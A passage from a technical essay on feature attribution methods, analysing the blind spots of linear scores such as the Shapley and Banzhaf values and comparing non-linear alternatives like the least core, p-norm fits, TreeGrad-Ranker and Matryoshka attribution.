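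Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs, but often no more than an attribution method does. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model ever responds to a supposedly irrelevant feature near some input, and the model does respond in 5% of the neighbourhood. If the developer compares the output with and without a change to the feature at 100 random points, the probability of missing the response is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. That takes 200 runs, within the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients usually need. The calculation is the same for a shallow tree and a large network. The test can't give certainty, since a complex model could behave differently in a region too small for the sample to hit.

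Whether passing the local test is enough also depends on the task. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, features that have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other features. For example, let $x_1$ be a patient's true temperature plus a measurement error, and let $x_2$ be the error alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the temperature exactly. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients assign importance to suppressors like $x_2$. That is correct for a developer who wants to know what the model uses, but misleading for a doctor who wants to know which measurements are related to the patient's temperature.

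Sarpong and Commey similarly explain many attribution failures as the result of using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. They want papers that claim a general improvement to state which failure the new method addresses and what it gives up in return.

Direct queries require access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant usually doesn't have, so the applicant may have to act on the attribution score alone. Günther and colleagues suggest giving such people additional information, such as how complex or stable the model is, along with the raw explanation. They still consider attributions a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. A developer can also follow up a suspicious score by running the model again.

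## Games that a linear method cannot tell apart

A game on $n$ features has $2^n$ payoffs, and an attribution method reduces them to $n$ scores. With 10 features, 1,024 payoffs become 10 numbers. If the method is linear in the game, each score is a weighted sum of the payoffs with fixed weights. The games whose scores are all zero are then the solutions of 10 linear equations in 1,024 unknowns, and they form a space of at least 1,014 dimensions, the method's null space. For any game $u$ in this space, any other game $v$ and any number $c$,

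$$\phi(v + cu) = \phi(v) + c\,\phi(u) = \phi(v)$$

The scores don't change when someone adds $u$ to a game, however large $c$ is.

### An invisible game

In the simplest example for the Shapley value, the game has value 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The corresponding model is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The first feature to join adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both score zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero to both.

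Adding this game to the running example gives the model $3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_1x_2$:

| Features present | Running example | With the invisible game added |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5 in both columns, so they don't show whether the features reinforce each other, as in the running example, or overlap, as in the new model.

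*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) splits a game into one component game per player, which shows what the Shapley values leave out. Each player's Shapley value is the payoff of its component for the full set of players. In the running example, the component for $x_1$ has payoffs of 2.25 for $x_1$ alone, −0.25 for $x_2$ alone and 2.5 for both. Adding the invisible game raises the first two payoffs to 2.75 and 0.25 but doesn't change the third, which is the only one that appears in the explanation.

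The same construction works for any group of two or more features. The game has value 1 when exactly one member of the group is present, and 0 otherwise. The first member to arrive adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Every member is equally likely to be first or second, so each member's average contribution is 0. Together with the constant game, which has value 1 for every subset, these games form a basis for the null space. For 10 features, the basis contains 1,014 games.

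### Moving the best ranking

Whether any of this matters depends on what the scores are for. Li and colleagues consider people who want to rank features, and judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC. Add the features one at a time from the top rank down, and sum the payoffs along the way:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi; v) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ contains the top $k$ features of the ranking $\pi$. A ranking does well if the payoff rises early. In an additive game, the best ranking orders the features by their individual contributions, which is also the order of their Shapley values.

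Take $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline. The ranking 1, 2, 3 has payoffs of 3, 5 and 6, for an AUC of 14, the highest possible. Now add twice the invisible game for $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives

$$3x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 - 4x_2x_3$$

The Shapley values are still 3, 2 and 1, but the ranking 1, 2, 3 now has an AUC of 16 and the ranking 2, 1, 3 has an AUC of 17, because $x_2$ is worth more than $x_1$ at the first step.

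Li and colleagues prove a general version for three or more features. One can sort all the rankings into at least two classes so that, for any game and any class, some change to the game puts all its best rankings in that class and leaves its Shapley values the same.

For each ranking, the proof counts the steps at which each invisible game has value 1. For a given group of features, this is the number of places between the group's first and second members in the ranking. Every ranking produces the same collection of counts but assigns them to different groups. To favour a particular ranking, the proof combines the invisible games, using that ranking's counts as weights. The ranking's AUC in the combined game is then the sum of its squared counts, and any ranking that assigns the counts differently has a lower AUC. Multiplying the combined game by a large enough constant makes it outweigh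 the original game.

With three features, a ranking and its reverse always have the same counts, so the theorem doesn't determine which is better. Shapley values do, because the difference between the two rankings' AUCs is exactly twice the difference between the Shapley values of the first and last features. So a ranking by Shapley values can't be the worst unless there is a tie, though it may not be the best.

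This protection disappears with four or more features. No two rankings then have the same counts, so each class contains a single ranking, and for every ranking there is a change that makes it the only best one.

The theorem does not give the size of the change needed. In the three-feature example, adding the invisible game once produces a tie, and adding any more of it changes the winner. A game with larger differences between its features would need a larger change.

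### Two good rankings and a bad one

Li and colleagues also give a four-player example in which the Shapley value finds the best ranking for each of two games and the worst ranking for their sum:

| | First game | Second game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of player 1 | −5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Score of player 2 | −3.67 | 0.42 | −3.25 |
| Score of player 3 | −0.33 | −2.42 | −2.75 |
| Score of player 4 | 2 | −3.25 | −1.25 |
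| Ranking by score | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| AUC of that ranking | 10 | 9 | −30 |
| Best possible AUC | 10 | 9 | 0 |

In the sum, player 1 alone has a payoff of −5, players 1 and 4 have −16, players 1, 3 and 4 have −1, and the full set has −8. The ranking 1, 4, 3, 2 therefore has an AUC of −30, the lowest of all 24 rankings. The best ranking is 4, 2, 1, 3, with payoffs of 3, −4, 9 and −8.

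Adding up scores from different games is correct, because the Shapley value is linear in the game, though Li and colleagues take the example as a warning against it. The problem is that the best ranking for a sum of games need not resemble the best rankings for the individual games, which in this example are exact opposites of each other.

Not every linear method fails on this game. The Banzhaf value, which is linear like the Shapley value, averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset of the other players. For the sum, it gives players 1 and 3 a score of 1.875 and players 2 and 4 a score of −0.625. The resulting ranking has an AUC between −7 and −2, depending on how one breaks the ties, which is close to the best. The Banzhaf value also has a null space, so it will fail on other games, but this example is evidence against the Shapley value's weights more than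 against linearity.

Li and colleagues report that random search found the example instantly, so such cases are common among games with random payoffs. This does not show how common they are among trained models.

### Comparing subsets

A user may want to compare two subsets of players instead of ranking all the players. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for training data, where the players are data points or data owners and the payoff is the trained model's accuracy.

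The paper's example has three clients and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, and each added client raises accuracy by 1/3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, while client 3 holds data from C. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, even though clients 1 and 3 together reach an accuracy of 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. Clients 1 and 2 together reach 2/3 in both. The two games differ by 1/3 of the invisible game for clients 1 and 2, whose data are interchangeable in the second case.

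Wang and colleagues use Bilodeau and colleagues' hypothesis test to ask whether $v(S_1) < v(S_2)$. For any two different subsets other than the empty and full sets, no rule based on the Shapley values beats random guessing in the worst case. The proof adds a large enough multiple of an invisible game to reverse the comparison. The argument needs at least three data points, because with two the difference between their Shapley values is exactly $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$.

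Accuracy can't exceed 1, which limits how much of an invisible game one can add. The worst-case bound still holds, since a small reversal between two nearly equal subsets is enough. But some scores then determine every payoff. If three data points score 1, 0 and 0, the first must raise accuracy from 0 to 1 whenever it joins a subset.

Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to other linear scores, including leave-one-out, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The extension can't hold for every pair of subsets, because the difference between two points' leave-one-out scores is exactly the difference in accuracy between removing one point and removing the other. A linear method can therefore be perfectly reliable for a comparison that its weights compute directly.

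In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues prove a more modest result that covers every linear method. They look for a subset of features that raises the prediction while the remaining features lower it, and measure this by

$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

For more than three features, every linear method has at least one pair of subsets for which a test based on the method's scores can do no better than guessing which subset has the larger $D$. The theorem doesn't imply that this holds for all pairs.

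Two games with the same Shapley values are easy to find. The first has four features, and its value is 1 when exactly one of the first three is present and 0 otherwise. Its $D$ is 0.5 for $\{1\}$ and −0.5 for $\{1, 2\}$. The second game has the opposite sign for every value, which reverses the comparison, but all the Shapley values are zero in both games.

### When the blind spot is harmless

These proofs allow any payoffs at all, and actual games have more structure. Wang and colleagues identify a large class for which the Shapley value always selects the best subset of every size. The payoff must be an increasing function of a sum with one fixed weight per player:

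$$v(S) = g\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

The running example belongs to this class, with weights of 2 and 1 and any $g$ that maps the totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 4. So the Shapley value can rank features correctly despite an interaction, as long as adding a feature with a larger weight is never worse than adding one with a smaller weight.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression are consistent with this. On clean data, models trained on the points with the highest Shapley values did only slightly better than models trained on randomly chosen points, and sometimes did worse. When many of the labels were flipped, selection by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. A mislabelled point is usually worse than a clean one whatever else is in the training set, so averaging over subsets loses little. The value of a clean point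 often depends on which other clean points are present.

Limiting a model's interactions also shrinks the null space. With 10 features, a model that combines at most two features in any interaction can produce only a 56-dimensional space of games. Within that space, the Shapley value's null space has 46 dimensions instead of 1,014. One of those is the constant game, which a user can safely ignore. The other 45 correspond to the pairs of features, so the Shapley value still doesn't reveal the overlap in the first example.

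### Using many linear methods at once

One could try to fill the gaps by calculating several sets of scores. In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) works out how much this can help when the scores are semivalues, the family of linear methods that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. A semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition the player joins.

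All semivalues together reveal each player's total Harsanyi dividends from groups of each size, and nothing else. For 10 players, that amounts to 91 independent numbers. A game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ has 1,023, so 932 dimensions remain invisible. With three players or fewer nothing is hidden, but with four there are games like

$$(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

when every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Multiplied out, this is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4$. Every feature takes part in one positive and one negative interaction, so its total for pairs is zero and every semivalue gives it a score of zero. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 nevertheless has an AUC of 1, while 1, 3, 2, 4 has an AUC of −1.

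Games with 10 players form a space of 1,023 dimensions. By Fried's formula, adding all the corresponding scores for pairs of players raises the number of dimensions that the scores determine from 91 to 336, and scores for groups of up to five players determine all 1,023.

Weighted Shapley values offer another way to recover everything about a game while keeping both linearity and one score per player. They divide each interaction according to fixed weights for the players instead of equally. Any one choice of weights still gives only 10 numbers, but Fried proves that the whole family determines the game completely. The semivalues as a family are limited because they treat all players alike. A user can therefore learn everything about a game from linear methods, but this takes far more than one list of scores.

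Fried also measures how visible particular games are to semivalues. Classical applications, such as dividing airport landing fees or a bankrupt's estate, score between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random game scores 0.089. Random payoffs are therefore a poor guide to how the Shapley value performs in those applications. But the classical games aren't machine-learning models, and Fried names feature attribution among the areas where interactions make the Shapley value seem inadequate.

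### Non-linear methods merge games too

Most of the dimension-count argument against linearity applies to any method that returns a short list of scores. A continuous method, linear or not, can't give different scores to every game when it turns $2^n$ payoffs into $n$ numbers. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, any continuous map from an $n$-dimensional sphere to $n$ numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. So around any game $v$, at any distance, there are two games $v + u$ and $v - u$ with identical scores.

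The result in *TreeGrad-Ranker* extends to continuous methods in the same way. Games in which the payoff of each subset is minus the payoff of its complement still have $2^{n-1}$ free payoffs. This is more than $n$ for three or more features, so some nonzero game $u$ has the same scores as $-u$. We can pick a subset where $u$ is positive and another, not its complement, where $u$ is zero or negative. The comparison of $D$ then has opposite results for $u$ and $-u$. The bound therefore also applies to the non-linear method that the paper proposes, whose scores also vary continuously with the payoffs.

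A discontinuous method could tell all games apart by encoding every payoff in the digits of one number, but nobody could read the result as an explanation.

The parity game shows that linear and non-linear methods can both assign zero to features that affect the payoff. The payoff is 1 when the number of features present is odd and 0 when it is even. With an even number of features in total, the Shapley values are equal by symmetry and sum to zero, so each is zero. Li and colleagues propose *p*-norm methods, which fit an additive game to the payoffs by minimising the *p*-norm of the errors. These methods are non-linear for more than two features unless $p = 2$. For parity, the best fit is 0.5 for every subset, because half of the subsets containing any given feature have odd size and half have even size. Every feature again scores zero, although adding or removing any one of them always changes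 the payoff.

That answer is correct for ranking features. The parity game's payoff depends only on how many features are present, so every ranking has the same AUC. But the answer is badly wrong for a user who wants to know whether the model responds to a feature.

Sometimes the non-linear method merges games that the Shapley value separates. In one of their proofs, Li and colleagues use a game with three players and an adjustable payoff $t$:

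| Coalition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2, or 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | $t$ |
| 2 and 3 | 4 |
| all three | 4 |

The version that minimises the largest error gives scores of 2, 1 and 1 for every $t$ from 3 to 5. The Shapley values change from 4/3 each at $t = 3$ to 2, 1 and 1 at $t = 5$. They retain more information here, but that information isn't needed to rank the players. Putting player 1 first is optimal throughout the range, although another ranking is equally good at $t = 3$. The Shapley values are all equal there, and an unlucky tie-break gives a ranking that isn't optimal.

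### Blind spots fixed in advance

If adding $u$ to one game leaves a linear method's attributions unchanged, then adding any multiple of $u$ to any other game also leaves them unchanged. A non-linear method may give $v + u$ and $v - u$ the same attributions for one $v$ and different attributions for another.

When ranking features, a method can safely ignore a change to a game if the change affects every ranking's AUC equally. Swapping two neighbouring features in a ranking alters only one of the subsets used to compute its AUC, so a harmless change can depend only on the number of features present. With 10 features, these harmless changes form an 11-dimensional space. A linear method ignores at least 1,014 dimensions, so it must also ignore changes that affect some rankings' AUC more than others. The same is true of every linear method with three or more features, whatever its weights.

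A non-linear method can avoid this failure. It could, for example, find the best ranking by brute force and score each feature by its position. Those scores would jump whenever a different ranking became the best and would be useless for judging how much a feature contributed, but they would always put the features in the best order. Giving up linearity lets a method discard information that a particular task doesn't need, but the method may then do worse at other tasks.

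A fixed null space is at least easy to inspect, because the games that span it are known before anyone trains a model. A user with enough payoffs can check how much of a game lies in it. Wang and colleagues suggest a related check, which fits a function from their favourable class to the payoffs already collected for estimating Shapley values and measures the errors. In their experiments, small errors tended to accompany good data selection. Large errors were less informative, because the Shapley value sometimes selected good data anyway.

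## Non-linear methods built to rank features

Someone who only wants to know which features to look at first doesn't need scores that add across models. The scores only have to put the features in the right order. Li and colleagues start with an additive game, where sorting the features by their contributions $x_i$ gives the best ranking. The reason is that, apart from a constant, the inclusion AUC of a ranking $\pi$ is

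$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(n+1-k)\,x_{\pi(k)}$$

The top feature counts $n$ times and the last one once, so sorting features by any method's scores amounts to replacing the game with an additive one and ranking its features perfectly. The quality of the ranking depends on how well the additive game approximates the original.

The least core and the *p*-norm methods improve the ranking by fitting the additive game differently. TreeGrad-Ranker and Matryoshka attribution instead use the model's gradients to adjust the scores or the features' weights step by step.

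### The least core

Game theorists define the core as the set of complete scores that give every coalition at least its own payoff, so that no coalition would earn more by leaving. Some games have no such scores. The least core allows a shortfall $e$ and makes it as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\;e\ge 0}\ e\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\le e\ \text{ for every } S,\qquad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

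According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), Yan and Procaccia proposed the least core as a way to value training data that relaxes linearity. In that setting, the shortfall is the subsidy that would keep every group of data owners from withdrawing. Features such as pixels and blood tests aren't participants who could withdraw, so using the least core for feature attribution needs another justification, such as the quality of its rankings.

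The least core usually contains many sets of scores. In the running example, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, any split of the total payoff of 4 that gives $x_1$ between 2 and 3 leaves no shortfall. The egalitarian least core picks the split with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each feature 2. The two features therefore tie, although putting $x_1$ first gives an AUC of 6 and putting $x_2$ first gives 5.

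Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core gives up only linearity. It keeps efficiency and equal treatment (another name for symmetry), and three further axioms:

- Consistency: if a new feature adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition, it scores $c$ and the other scores stay the same.
- Monotonicity: a feature that never lowers the payoff doesn't get a negative score, and one that never raises it doesn't get a positive score.
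- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every payoff changes no score.

Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, use an example to show how much the choice of least-core member matters. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors contribute 5 each. A coalition gets a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. The useful players therefore earn 100 by themselves, but all six players together earn only 50.

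The table gives the scores. The nucleolus is the member of the least core that also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on. The last column shows a linear method, which averages each player's marginal contributions over groups of exactly four other players.

| Player | Shapley value | Egalitarian least core | Nucleolus | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, 6 | 7 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 6 |
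| Useful, 8 | 9 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 8 |
| Useful, 12 | 13 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 12 |
| Useful, 14 | 15 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 14 |
| Each distractor | 3 | −10 | −10 | −7 |

The Shapley value gives the distractors positive scores because they help in almost every coalition. In the least core, the smallest possible shortfall is 30, so the useful players must receive at least 70 of their 100. That leaves at most −20 for the two distractors.

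This example is weaker evidence against linearity than it looks. The linear method in the last column also gives the distractors negative scores and, unlike the egalitarian least core, orders the useful players correctly. The Shapley value fails here because it puts little weight on the one coalition where a distractor does harm. Even so, its ranking is the best possible, with an AUC of 269, because it puts the distractors last. The egalitarian least core's ranking has an AUC between 241 and 269, depending on how one breaks ties.

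In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study the same effect in image classifiers. They added a red marker to every dog picture and to some cat pictures. On a cat picture, the marker can lower the score for "cat" even when the classifier still classifies the picture correctly. In these tests and on a set of natural images, the Shapley value and other methods often gave distractors more credit than the least core did.

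Their theory also suggests that the weights matter. They compare the least core with semivalues such as the Shapley value. For distractors that do more harm as more of the image becomes visible, the gap between a semivalue and the least core shrinks as the semivalue puts more weight on large coalitions. They also warn that extreme weights can miss a feature's real support in smaller coalitions.

Large games have too many coalitions to check them all. When Kera and colleagues computed the least core from a sample of coalitions, they still identified the useful players well but often missed the harmful ones. A sample can easily omit the few coalitions in which the harm appears.

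Results on training data are mixed too. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports experiments that removed the highest-valued training points, 5% at a time, and retrained the model. On the Boston housing and diabetes datasets, removing the points ranked highest by the least core hurt the model's performance more than removing those ranked highest by the Shapley value. The reverse was true on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

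### The *p*-norm methods

Completeness limits how well the least core can fit a game. If the scores must sum to a fixed total, giving too much to one coalition means giving less to everyone else, so a limit on shortfalls also limits excesses. But the limit on an excess is looser or tighter than the limit on a shortfall by

$$v(N)+v(\emptyset)-v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$$

which is 1 for either feature in the running example. Li and colleagues see this term as an obstacle to a close fit. They drop completeness, treat errors in both directions alike, and let the constant $b$ vary:

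$$\min_{x,\,b}\ \Big(\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big|\,b+\sum_{i\in S}x_i-v(S)\Big|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For $p = \infty$, the method minimises the largest error. If several sets of scores fit equally well, it again takes the one with the smallest sum of squares.

A larger $p$ gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. An error of 3 counts 9 times as much as an error of 1 when $p = 2$, and 243 times as much when $p = 5$. When $p = 2$, the fit is ordinary least squares with equal weight on every subset, and the scores are Banzhaf values.

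With two features, every $p$ above 1 gives the same scores, which are 2.5 and 1.5 in the running example. Differences begin with three features. Consider

$$f = x_1x_2x_3 + c\,x_4$$

with every feature at 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. By consistency, $x_4$ scores $c$ for every $p$ above 1. For the other three features, the best fit to the product outputs $-s$, 0, $s$ and $2s$ when zero, one, two or three of them are present. Balancing the errors gives each of these features the score

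$$s=\frac{1}{2+2^{1/(p-1)}}$$

| Method | Score of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5-norm | 0.167 |
| Banzhaf value (2-norm) | 0.25 |
| 5-norm | 0.314 |
| ∞-norm | 0.333 |
| Shapley value | 0.333 |

If $c = 0.3$, the best ranking puts $x_4$ last, with an AUC of 2.3. The Banzhaf value puts $x_4$ first, with an AUC of 2.2, while the 5-norm gives the best ranking. The product is nonzero for only one of the eight combinations of its features, and the 5-norm fit has to account for that one large payoff.

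But the Shapley value, which is linear, also finds the best ranking. Every semivalue averages a feature's marginal contribution when each of the other features is present with some probability $t$. The Banzhaf value uses $t = 0.5$, and weighted Banzhaf values use some other fixed $t$. The Shapley value averages equally over all $t$ from 0 to 1, while Beta Shapley values give more weight to either small or large values of $t$. In the product, a feature's average marginal contribution is $t^2$, so linear methods can give it any score between 0 and 1. A linear method uses the same weights for every game, whereas a *p*-norm method in effect adapts them to the payoffs.

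### Which axioms survive

For every $p$ above 1, including $\infty$, the *p*-norm methods satisfy consistency, equal treatment, monotonicity and translation invariance.

The condition for the best fit explains why only $p = 2$ gives linear scores when there are more than two features. For finite $p$ above 1, the errors for all subsets that contain a given feature, each raised to the power $p-1$ with its sign kept, must sum to zero. When $p = 2$, this condition is a linear equation, so the scores are linear in the payoffs.

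To show that no other finite $p$ works, Li and colleagues suppose that the scores are linear. For three players, linearity and the other axioms force the scores to be the Banzhaf value. They then give a game where the Banzhaf value leaves errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3 for the four subsets that contain a particular player. These errors balance only if $3 = 3^{p-1}$, which means $p = 2$. A separate game rules out $p = \infty$.

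Additivity fails, so the scores can't be combined across models. But doubling every payoff still doubles the scores, and reversing the sign of every payoff reverses their signs. The scores therefore keep the output's units and show direction, unlike variance-based scores.

The case $p = 1$ breaks consistency. Suppose one player has a payoff of 3 alone, another has a payoff of 2 alone, and the payoff is 1 with both present and 0 with neither. Scores of zero with any constant from 1 to 2 give the smallest total error. Now add a third player who contributes exactly 1 to every coalition. Keeping the earlier scores and constant and giving this player a score of 1 produces a total error of 8, but so does giving everyone zero and setting the constant to 2. The tie-break selects the zeros, so the third player gets a score of 0 instead of 1.

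Li and colleagues also define weighted versions, in which a coalition's weight depends on its size. At $p = 2$ these are the weighted Banzhaf values. The weighted versions satisfy the same axioms for finite $p$ above 1, but it is still a conjecture that $p = 2$ is again the only linear case.

### Results on twelve datasets

Li and colleagues trained a model of five boosted trees on each of twelve datasets and ranked the features for 100 inputs per model. To compute a payoff when a feature is missing, they followed both branches at each split on that feature and weighted each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. For classifiers, they used the logit of a randomly chosen class as the output.

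On the six datasets with fewer than 20 features, they fitted the non-linear methods to every subset. On the others, they sampled 1,000 subsets per feature, or 57,000 for a model with 57 features. The linear methods were exact on every dataset. The table gives average inclusion AUCs, where higher is better. Its last column shows the best of ten Beta Shapley values, including the Shapley value itself.

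| Dataset | Features | 1.5-norm | Banzhaf (2-norm) | 5-norm | ∞-norm | Egalitarian least core | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture phases | 32 | 10.11 | 10.32 | 10.77 | 10.37 | 10.19 | 10.28 |
| Theorem proving | 51 | 30.72 | 31.52 | 33.50 | 31.97 | 30.08 | 30.56 |
| Wave energy | 48 | 17.63 | 17.77 | 18.09 | 16.90 | 17.16 | 17.65 |
| Jannis | 54 | 21.70 | 24.53 | 27.27 | 25.23 | 25.19 | 24.21 |
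| Spambase | 57 | 26.37 | 26.67 | 26.74 | 26.07 | 26.14 | 26.83 |
| Superconduct | 81 | 31.39 | 31.58 | 31.67 | 30.35 | 31.95 | 31.64 |
| Letter | 16 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 4.52 |
| EEG eye state | 14 | 4.26 | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.18 | 4.06 | 4.44 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 2.76 | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| Elevators | 18 | 8.03 | 8.01 | 8.04 | 7.95 | 8.15 | 8.12 |
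| Credit | 10 | 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.36 |

The most direct test of linearity is to compare the 5-norm with the Banzhaf value. Neither satisfies completeness, and both weight all subsets equally, so they differ only in $p$. The 5-norm does better on 11 of the 12 datasets. The gain is 2.74 on Jannis and 1.98 on theorem proving, but less than 0.1 on six of those 11.

Non-linearity alone doesn't produce this gain. The 1.5-norm is also non-linear, but it ranks features worse than the Banzhaf value on ten datasets, equally well on one and slightly better on one. The ∞-norm beats the Banzhaf value on only four. Rankings improve when large errors count more than they do in least squares, but get worse again when only the largest error counts.

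The 5-norm also beats the best Beta Shapley value on eight datasets, but this is little evidence about the effect of linearity, because the Banzhaf value, which is linear, also beats it on eight.

Comparisons with the Shapley value often combine two changes, giving up efficiency and giving up linearity. The *p*-norm methods other than $p = 2$ make both, so either change could explain why one of them outperforms the Shapley value. Beta Shapley values give up efficiency but stay linear. According to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), their purpose is to reduce variance and make data valuation more robust.

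Li and colleagues regard efficiency, also called completeness, as unhelpful for ranking. Their table allows a rough check of this, because the ∞-norm is similar to the egalitarian least core but doesn't require completeness. The ∞-norm does better than the egalitarian least core on five datasets, worse on six and equally well on one, so dropping completeness brings no clear benefit here, though other methods may differ.

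Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method is best on every dataset. Counting the 2.5-norm and 10-norm, which they also tested, five methods each come first on at least one dataset. A non-linear method leads on ten of the twelve, but a user would have to know in advance which non-linear method to choose.

With few features, once every payoff is known, one can find the best ranking directly and exactly by working up from small subsets to large ones. The best AUC for a subset is its own payoff plus the best AUC among its subsets with one member fewer. With 18 features, this takes about 2.4 million steps, which is trivial for a computer. The exact *p*-norm fits already use every payoff, so finding the best possible ranking on the six smaller datasets would have taken little extra computation. A fitted score is more useful when there are too many subsets to list, or when the user also wants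 to know how much each feature contributes.

### TreeGrad-Ranker

In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues try to optimise the ranking more directly. They judge rankings for decision trees with two metrics. The insertion metric is the inclusion AUC divided by the number of features. The deletion metric adds features from the bottom of the ranking up, and a lower value is better. A good ranking therefore starts with features that raise the output and ends with features that lower it.

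To do well on both, they look for the subset $S$ with the largest $D(S)$, half the difference between its payoff and that of the remaining features. Finding the best subset directly is impractical in general, so they let each feature $i$ be present with a probability $z_i$. If $F(z)$ is the expected payoff, the problem becomes

$$\max_{z\in[0,1]^n}\ \tfrac12\big[F(z)-F(\mathbf{1}-z)\big]$$

If one subset is better than all others, this version has the same solution.

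The algorithm starts with every probability at 0.5. It computes the slope of the objective in each $z_i$, moves the probabilities in that direction, and resets any that leave the range from 0 to 1. After repeating this many times, it takes each feature's average slope as its score. With one step, the scores are exactly the Banzhaf value, which is linear. Later steps make the scores non-linear, because the points where the slopes are measured then depend on the model.

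Even then, pairwise interactions aren't enough to make the method non-linear. In the running example, the objective simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,(5z_1+3z_2-4)$$

so the slopes are 2.5 and 1.5 wherever the algorithm goes. The same cancellation happens for any product of two features. If a game has no interactions among three or more features, TreeGrad-Ranker gives the same scores as the Banzhaf value, and the Shapley value gives them too.

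For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature's slope is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 once all three probabilities reach 1. The paper's experiments use 100 steps and a step size of 5. With those settings, the probabilities reach 1 after one step, and each score is about 0.498. The scores sum to almost 1.5, but the product raises the output by only 1, so the method isn't complete.

These scores can also produce a worse ranking. In $x_1x_2x_3 + 0.4x_4$, the feature $x_4$ scores 0.4, so TreeGrad-Ranker puts it last. This gives an AUC of 2.4, whereas putting $x_4$ first gives 2.6. The deletion metric also favours putting $x_4$ first, as the Banzhaf value does. TreeGrad-Ranker misses this ranking because its objective is to find the best subset of features. Every feature here raises the output, so the best subset contains all of them, which doesn't determine their order.

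Li and colleagues prove that a feature's score is always a weighted average of its marginal contributions, with weights that depend on the model and the input. The method satisfies equal treatment, monotonicity and a strong form of the dummy axiom, in which a feature that always adds $c$ gets a score of $c$.

The paper compares TreeGrad-Ranker with a greedy search, the Banzhaf value and the best of nine Beta Shapley values, using nine datasets and 200 inputs per model. The best Beta Shapley value was chosen separately for each input, which makes the comparison demanding because a user wouldn't normally do this. TreeGrad-Ranker was clearly better on insertion. The abstract reports significantly better performance on both insertion and deletion, but the discussion of the results describes TreeGrad-Ranker as only "competitive" on deletion.

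The search also takes more computation than exact Shapley values. For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, its 100 steps take time proportional to $100L$, compared with $LD$ for Shapley values, and $D$ was between 10 and 50 in these experiments. A variant that uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, came close to its final performance after about ten steps.

### Matryoshka attribution

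The structure of decision trees allows gradients to be computed exactly with little computation. For language models, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking by training. Here the features are parts of the network, such as attention heads (units that move information between words) or single neurons. The method trains on pairs of inputs that call for different answers, such as a sentence with a plural subject and the same sentence with a singular one.

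For each pair, the network runs on the original input, but some components take the values they would have on the other input. A mask value $\alpha_i$ of 1 keeps component $i$'s own computation, 0 replaces it fully, and values in between blend the two. The payoff is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other answer.

Each component has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At every training step, the algorithm draws a random budget $k$ and sets the mask to

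$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

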